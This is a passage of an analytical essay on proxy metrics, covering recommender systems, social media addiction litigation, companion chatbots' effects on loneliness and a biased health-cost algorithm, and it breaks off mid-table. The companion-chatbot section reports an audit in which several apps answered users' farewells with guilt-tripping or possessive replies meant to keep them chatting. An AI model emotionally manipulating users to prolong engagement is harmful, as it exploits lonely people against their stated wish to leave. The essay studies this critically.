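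The duties also restrict how a company may correct a substitution failure. Lange imagines a developer who makes an assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for users. The developer expects to lose engagement and announces the change in advance. Lange thinks this is still a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right, because users never authorised it to reshape the assistant around its own view of what is good for them. This is a form of the objection to paternalism. A team that found long chats with its assistant were making people lonelier would need to justify shortening them, and should consider a setting that lets users choose.

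An older dispute suggests how much resistance such duties would meet. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", who would owe users duties like those doctors and lawyers owe patients and clients. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) replied that the idea could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms. They argued that even this would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, undermine basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. They also feared that the idea would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, Piety agreed that supporters of the idea were vague about how a company could serve shareholders and users at once.

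*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) is one defense of the proposal. The conflict with shareholders isn't unique to technology, since banks that manage trusts also have shareholders but still owe duties to the people whose money they hold. But a bank can charge for managing a trust well, while a company that earns more the longer people chat may lose much of its income if it is loyal to its users.

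Lange answers Khan and Pozen by asking for less than Balkin did. The duties he proposes apply only to assistants that people come to rely on over time, not to platforms in general, and they would supplement regulation. He recognises that this only partly answers the fear of complacency, because a company could adopt a few of his measures, announce that it has complied and leave the conflict in place. Khan and Pozen question whether fiduciary law is a good remedy. They don't show that developers owe their users nothing, so their criticism doesn't refute the fourth premise. But a company that depends on engagement has a strong incentive to conclude that it has neutralised its own conflict of interest, and reviewers checking that conclusion would need access to the company's training data and commercial independence from it.

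## Recommender systems: viewing time in place of value to the viewer

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user, and in what order. Over the years, the owners of the largest systems have changed the metric they optimize for more than once, usually after finding that the old one rewarded something they didn't want. YouTube and Facebook both said these changes brought the metric closer to what users value.

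### YouTube: clicks, minutes and stars

YouTube wanted to help people find videos worth watching, and at first it treated a click as a sign that they had. Misleading titles and thumbnails make clicks unreliable, because a viewer who clicks and leaves disappointed counts as much as one who stays to the end. In 2012 the company began to rank videos by how long people watched them. It kept the new metric even though views immediately fell by 20%, a figure given in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), a company post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive who worked on the change.

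Goodrow had argued for watch time with an example that appears in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). Someone searches for how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute, while another lasts ten minutes, is full of jokes and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. Goodrow wanted YouTube to favour the longer video because he believed that people who watch for longer are happier. That is reasonable for a viewer who wants to be entertained, but not for one who needs to tie a bow tie quickly.

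YouTube then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and reached it that October. But Goodrow wrote that long viewing did not guarantee a good experience. YouTube therefore asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted viewing time as "valued" only if the rating was four or five. Most people don't answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict the rating each viewer would have given, and held back some real answers to check the model's predictions.

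Ratings are a better measure of value to the viewer than minutes watched, because a viewer can report that a long video was a waste of time. But each rating covers only one video. Someone might give five stars to each of twelve videos and still wish they had stopped after the third.

Satisfaction and viewing time don't always conflict. Goodrow reported that when YouTube began to demote sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Outsiders made the more serious charge that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos, but the evidence for this is weaker than many people assume. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites later studies which found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions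 and links on other sites.

### Facebook: points for "meaningful" interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about can make us less lonely, whereas passively watching videos may not be as good for us. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall.

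The teams still needed something to count, so they assigned points to different kinds of interaction. The Wall Street Journal published the scale in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30, with adjustments for the relationship between the people involved. Two substantial comments were therefore worth as much as 60 likes, whether they were congratulations or insults. The documents also revealed a commercial reason for the change, a decline in comments, likes and reshares in 2017.

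Facebook's researchers soon warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they posted to suit the new ranking, and one party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, since the parties adapted to the score to serve their own aims.

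Facebook revised the weights several times, and in September 2020 it stopped giving any points for the angry-face reaction. According to internal documents that The Washington Post reported in 2021, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were as active as before. So rewarding anger had not increased engagement. Facebook did check its metric, but it took more than two years to correct it, and the public learned the details only because an employee leaked them. In response to the reports, the company said that political division had been growing since long before its ranking change.

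### What an audit of Twitter found

Other platforms have relied on similar predictions. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet. In December 2021 TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Some platforms also use surveys and "do not recommend" buttons, but few users respond, so engagement has remained the main target. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia still describe platforms as optimising for engagement.

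If engagement were a good proxy for what users value, a feed ranked by engagement should contain more of what they say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023, after preregistering their hypotheses and planned analysis. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so the person couldn't see them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

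Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, rated how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility to the author's political opponents, and how it changed their own view of each side.

The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

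| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement timeline than with the chronological one. Participants wanted the engagement timeline's tweets only slightly more overall, though this still means the results are not evidence that it was worse as a whole. They wanted its political tweets less, as the theory of inconsistent preferences would predict.

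The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and unhappy people might not return. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of the other three emotions, including anger. The other findings don't seem to depend on how partisan readers judge tweets, because the researchers got similar results for the tweets' content when they used GPT-4, a language model, to label the tweets independently.

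The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom people chose to follow. The extra anger therefore came from the algorithm's selection and not just from users following angry accounts. But the comparison doesn't fully separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices, because over the years the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

### The drawback of ranking by what people say they want

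In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This stated-preference timeline was less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

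But the tweets that disappeared were mostly from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because readers were willing to keep seeing insults they agreed with. Compared with the engagement timeline, the new timeline also produced no statistically significant improvement in readers' opinions of either side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore give people more of what they want while showing them fewer opposing views.

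When several tweets had the same score, the researchers tried ranking those without political hostility first, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. It also added a goal that the readers had not chosen, so someone has to justify that goal to them.

The result may partly reflect the small supply of tweets. Half of the twenty came from the engagement algorithm, so readers who would have welcomed civil tweets from political opponents may not have had any to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, so it doesn't show lasting effects. In 2023 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, Guess and colleagues changed people's feeds for up to three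 months and found no significant effect on their hostility towards political opponents.

Kim and colleagues found less evidence of a bubble when they asked young Americans to design a news feed. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds to show how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with those sources significantly more often. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then getting many more that they didn't want.

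In interviews, 20 of the participants, aged 19 to 24, built a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They named the values the feed should serve, such as accuracy and diversity, then chose and ordered posts from a set of 15. The researchers compared the results with a feed that ranked the same posts by the engagement they had originally received. The participants' feeds ranked trustworthy sources higher than the engagement feed did and were about as politically mixed. They resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

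This doesn't contradict the Twitter audit, because the tasks differ. People designing a feed for somebody else may be more high-minded than people choosing what to read themselves, and the 15 posts were politically mixed from the start. The researchers also excluded the four people who showed no gap between coins and clicks, because they wanted to learn how people explain such a gap, not how common it is. Together, the two studies suggest that people are more likely to include political opponents when asked what a good feed should contain than when asked whether they want more tweets like a given one. A company that replaces engagement with stated preference therefore still has to choose which question to ask.

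### What the K.G.M. jury decided

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers (Claims Journal, *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that a childhood addiction to social media had made her mental health problems worse. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Of the $6 million total, Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages, the Daily Journal reported.

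Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay, which they argued could lead to longer and less intentional use (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta and Google both questioned throughout the trial whether the case strayed into content that the law protects. Google also maintained that YouTube is "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

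In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. She also rejected a free-speech defence under the First Amendment, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

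Litigation has also made internal company documents public. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design* summarises some that concern Meta and TikTok. Very few minors used safety tools such as screen-time limits and "take a break" reminders, in many cases under 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not switch on the reminders, so it had good reason to expect them to change very little. These figures don't show what viewing-time targets the companies gave their teams, though YouTube's billion-hour goal had been public for years.

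The verdict establishes less about the choice of metric than the headlines suggest. The jury decided that negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, not that it was the only cause or that the average user is worse off. Experiments in which people stop using a platform, covered later, are better evidence about the average user. The jury also didn't have to decide whether watch time is a poor proxy for value to viewers, or what YouTube should measure instead. A ranking metric affects viewers largely through the content it selects, and the jurors had to disregard content. Their verdict therefore bears more directly on features like autoplay, which prolong a session whatever is playing.

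KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reported that the jury also found that the companies had acted with malice. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes Kuhl's ruling as finding substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" in how Meta ran Instagram. If that is right, the company knew about the harm and continued anyway, so the case doesn't fit the definition of a substitution failure very well, and better measurement alone won't solve the problem.

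### Limits on time as a remedy

No second Los Angeles jury has decided these claims yet. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in the next case in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that, in a separate case, Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a trial over social media addiction among teenagers. Meta denied the states' allegations, so this agreement doesn't establish the facts either.

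The settlement between Meta and the states requires changes to the product. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hire an independent auditor and offer young users a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) says the agreement gives Meta six months to make the changes. California has gone further with a law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. Meta, Google and TikTok are appealing against a court's refusal to suspend the law, and in August they asked a judge to block its enforcement during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube ask judge to block California's addictive feed law* (2026).

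The time limit is likely to affect far more teenagers than the old reminders did, because it applies unless a parent removes it. But it still uses minutes as a proxy, this time for harm, so two hours of messages from close friends count the same as two hours of videos that a teenager regrets watching. The unpersonalised feed addresses the ranking metric more directly, but teenagers have to choose it, and Meta's figures on optional tools suggest few will.

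## Companion chatbots: conversation in place of relief from loneliness

A companion chatbot generates the conversation itself, whereas a recommender system selects from things other people have made, so the chatbot's developers can adjust every reply. Many users of companion chatbots are lonely, and the companies know this. Replika, a companion app with about 2.5 million active users, has advertised itself as "here to make you feel HEARD, because it genuinely cares about you". For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues interviewed Replika's chief executive and investors, who all said that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less so. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested AI companions as a solution to loneliness in America, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

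### What the makers measure

These promises are about a need, but the companies that have published their objectives were trying to increase engagement. Chai's researchers worked on conversation length and retention, and XiaoIce's team on turns per session. Because platforms rarely disclose the rewards they train on, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, used about 47,000 turns of real conversation to infer which kinds of reply each system favours. When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions and stayed warm, while GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, tended to give advice. A follow-up question can show concern, but it also keeps the conversation going, and researchers can't tell from a transcript which of the two a company rewarded.

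The makers of general assistants say they want more than a user's immediate approval. Anthropic says so in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI said so after an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. These are statements of intent, and neither company has to publish the metrics its teams track each week.

In September 2026 a team at Meta gave an unusually detailed account of one such figure. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, start from a practical problem. An A/B test of Meta's assistant takes seven days to produce a result, and the teams have more candidate versions than they can test. They wanted to predict which versions would raise engagement before any user saw them. Their method has four steps:

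1. They took logged conversations and labelled each one 1 if the user began a new session within six hours of the old one ending, and 0 otherwise.
2. They trained a classifier, a language model with a yes-or-no output, to predict that label from the conversation and the assistant's reply.
3. Each candidate version answers the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations. The classifier scores the answers, and the team compares the average with that of a control version.
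4. A formula fitted to earlier experiments combines the difference in scores with three other facts about the two versions and predicts the change in engagement.

Li and colleagues checked such predictions against 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The best test comes from 113 of those comparisons, in eight experiments that ran after they had finalized the formula. The formula predicted a clear change in 75 of the 113. The experiments confirmed 58 of these predictions and found no clear change in the other 17, so none showed a clear change in the opposite direction.

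The classifier's score did much worse without the formula, getting the direction wrong 31 times. All 31 errors came from comparing models in different capability tiers, and the formula corrected them largely because it accounted for the tier. So the chance of a quick return sometimes predicted even the following week's engagement poorly. When both versions came from the same tier, the formula's advantage over the raw score was small enough to be luck. Meta uses the tool mostly for same-tier comparisons, to choose between saved versions of a model in training and between sets of standing instructions.

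Li and colleagues write, "The optimization target is not user welfare." They add that the six-hour label can't show whether someone came back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't, and that a system tuned to it could reward needlessly long interaction. They use the scores only to decide which versions to test, not which to launch, and they don't train the assistant on them. These limits offer some protection, but a team that repeatedly tests the versions with the highest predicted return will still tend to end up with a product that brings people back. The A/B test that follows also measures engagement. Human reviewers contribute to the decision before a launch, but the method gives them no measure of whether users are better off.

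The product is a general assistant that can use tools, not a companion, so for much of what it does, the label may be an acceptable proxy. The label is far more ambiguous when a person opens the app four times in one evening because nobody else is around.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell is useful evidence because the user has just said they want to stop.

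The researchers had GPT-4o play the user to see how companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply tried to keep the user from leaving by emotional means, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
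|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot spoke as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by describing itself grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, the exception, is evidence that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time.

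The audit doesn't establish that anyone designed these replies. They could come from the models' training data, which includes much fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay, or from the dramatic personalities of the characters that several of the apps offer. Chai, whose researchers openly trained for longer conversations, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps. But a company that measures time in the app has little reason to remove replies that keep users there longer.

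De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain farewell and 98 seconds after a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The other four tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not.

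The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One participant told a pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough". All of these replies would count as engagement in the company's logs. A further experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so they may not benefit the company for long either. However, these were single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year may feel more guilt and less irritation.

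### Fifteen minutes of relief

The conversations may still help. A product with the wrong objective can benefit its users, as it did the isolated person in the 20-hour example, even though the company cared only about hours.

The best evidence of benefit comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who ran several experiments on loneliness. In one, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and asked them to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

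| How people spent 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as a human stranger did, while the change in the YouTube group could have been due to chance. Each group had only 32 to 58 people. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusingly worded question, but the results held when they included those people.

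A larger experiment with 1,381 people suggests why companion chatbots reduce loneliness. Everyone talked to the same underlying model, which was given different instructions for each group. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a chatbot that would only do grammar, sums and unit conversions. The feeling of being heard accounted for more of the difference than the quality of the conversation did. Replika's slogan therefore describes something people do get from these products.

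In another experiment, most of the relief wore off by the next day's session. For a week, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered the questions about loneliness. Loneliness in the first group fell by about six points during each day's chat, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, but by only about a point from one day to the next. It fell slightly more from day to day in the comparison group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may themselves have felt like someone checking in. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

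The same experiment offers some support for counting messages. People who sent more messages felt slightly more relief, by 0.08 points per message. The link was barely statistically significant, and it concerns how people felt when the chat ended.

### Trials that lasted weeks

The evidence is less encouraging for loneliness that persists after the app closes. A trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. They answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam was no more effective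 than the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, which makes the result more surprising. Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot doesn't need support. De Freitas instead points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, that a fellow student can introduce you to other people, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The points about human partners may well explain why texting a student worked. Of his points, only the one about memory could explain why two weeks of conversation with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence a day.

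Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and analysed the 155 who finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in their social lives as measured by an 18-item scale, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

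The one difference during the study was that, after one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The gap had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpreted it as a wish to connect with other people, which would be a good sign if it led anyone to see friends. But the questions didn't specify human company, and a stronger desire for company could also be a sign of loneliness.

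Both trials also recorded who continued afterwards, which allows a rough check on retention as a proxy. Among the students, those who had texted another person were the most likely to continue, followed by the chatbot group and then the journal group, so the activity that relieved loneliness was also the one people were most likely to keep up. In the Replika trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, against 22% who had kept chatting, although neither activity had done more for loneliness than the other. A product team with only the retention figures would have wrongly concluded that the word games relieved loneliness more than chatting did.

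### Why heavy users are lonelier

The worrying results concern people who talk to chatbots a lot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or free choice). Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company has at least helped to measure loneliness among its users.

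Every group used a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent with others, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The effects of the random assignment are uncertain. The March 2025 version of the paper reports that, for the same amount of daily use, people in the voice groups ended slightly less lonely than those who typed, while people given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The voices clearly lengthened the conversations. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text for 4.4. This design change raised use by about 40%, but there is no good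 evidence that it made people more or less lonely.

Within the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers allowed for their starting points. But participants chose how long to continue after the first five minutes, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked for longer because of it. The associations were also small. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the study provides no evidence about people who chat for hours.

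In a longer study, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, leaving them to choose whether to use chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* gives the number of participants as 2,149. The results depended on how loneliness was measured. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, according to the abstract of *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected later.

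Following the same people over time shows which change came first, which a single survey can't do. It still can't exclude a third cause, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, that leads someone to use a chatbot and later makes them lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that this is why he would not call the pattern a spiral, though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop. He compared chatbots to "social junk food". The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* calls the study exploratory, but The Star reported it under a headline saying that a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

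Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using it. People who gave that reason had lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 in the study's main model (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more, although intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

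If chatbots made up for missing friends, the link between using them for companionship and wellbeing should be more positive among people who have few friends. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, and an equivalence test indicated that any difference was very small. That counts against the most hopeful view of these products, but the survey was taken at one point in time, and people who turn to a chatbot for company may have been unhappier to begin with. The wellbeing scale also included loneliness, social support and belonging, so a person who needs a companion will score lower on it almost by definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a vicious circle in which the chatbot reduces real contact and deepens loneliness. This may be happening, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that chatbot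 use causes loneliness.

### Doing no good and doing harm

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. People usually feel less lonely right after a chat, but those asked after two or three weeks how lonely they generally are do no better than people who played word games or kept a journal. The same person may feel better every evening for a month and still be just as lonely at the end of it.

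The evidence that chatbots fail to relieve lasting loneliness is fairly good because it comes from randomized trials, but there are only two, both of modest size. The evidence that chatbots make loneliness worse is weaker. The signs of harm come from people who chose how much to use them, and people assigned a chatbot did not end up lonelier than the others in any trial with a comparison group. According to UBC News, Li's team says its study does not show that chatbots are harmful.

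The trials can't show that the products are harmless either. They assigned ten or fifteen minutes of use a day, mostly to people who had not sought out a companion chatbot, but the concern is about people who seek one out and talk to it for hours. The effect on users also depends on what the chatbot replaces. If a student talks to Sam instead of texting a classmate who would have helped, the student is worse off even if Sam has no effect on their loneliness.

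The amount of conversation is a poor measure of whether a companion chatbot relieves loneliness. Within a single session, more messages were associated with slightly more relief, but over a month, more minutes of conversation were associated with more loneliness.

### The case for companions

A defender of these products can accept nearly all of this and still reasonably argue that relief is worth having even if it wears off by the next day, just as a painkiller is useful even if the pain returns. An evening that feels less lonely has some value in itself, particularly for someone who will have another such evening tomorrow. A companion is available at 3 a.m., costs little or nothing, and doesn't require the courage it takes to call an acquaintance. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to keep them from suicide. The figure is self-reported and has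 no comparison group, but with millions of users, it would matter a great deal if this were true of even a small share.

He also cites a six-week trial that had a better outcome than the two shorter ones. College students who used a companion designed for wellbeing became less lonely than those without the app and felt more connected to their university. It is easier to show a benefit over no activity than over a journal or a word game, because simply taking part in something can lift people's spirits. Still, the result fits the difference between Flourish and the other apps in the farewell audit. Even if both run on the same language model, a companion that encourages its users to meet people is a different product from one that asks them not to leave.

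The argument is strongest for people with no better alternative. Texting a classmate worked for first-year students, who live among thousands of potential friends. Dunn, senior author on both that study and the year-long survey, told UBC News that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, "such as elderly adults". The Character.AI survey found no special benefit for people with few friends, but it could not compare isolated users with similar people who had no chatbot.

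None of the trials described here set out to recruit isolated older people. The average participant was about 34 in the Replika trial and about 40 in the ChatGPT study, and both samples included many people with partners. Companion chatbots might harm older people as well as help them. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family members or pets, and so have fewer others to care for, may be especially susceptible to a chatbot that acts hurt when they try to leave. If he is right, a chatbot optimized for engagement could most easily exploit the users with the best reason to want a companion.

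De Freitas and colleagues describe a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people two to five times a week for about ten minutes. Where a service like that exists, companion chatbots should be judged against it. But callers have to be found, trained and usually paid, and for someone in a remote area without such a programme, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be spending the evening alone.

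## Health tools: spending in place of illness

Researchers who study companion chatbots usually have to guess what the companies optimise and then run their own trials. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, objective and predictions of an algorithm used in American health care, along with the later health of the people it scored. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they found that software meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs selected the most expensive patients instead.

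### What the algorithm predicted

Care-management programmes give people with complicated health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments, so that somebody coordinates their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide whom to offer a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

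Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Spending is an attractive target because insurers already record it for everyone, whereas health has many dimensions and no single measure, and because sicker people generally cost more to treat. The health data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also gave weight to whether a measure was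 available and easy to predict.

The algorithm looked unbiased when judged by how well it predicted cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have average costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, but it also judged them by how well they predicted cost, so it could not have found a problem with using cost as the measure.

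The researchers then measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions and looking at blood pressure and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

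The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Whichever reasons apply, a more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped, because Black patients' costs really were lower.

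### An invented example: three patients and two places

Anna and Beth are equally ill. Anna lives near a hospital and sees her specialists regularly, while Beth has two jobs and misses appointments. Carl is a little healthier than either of them.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
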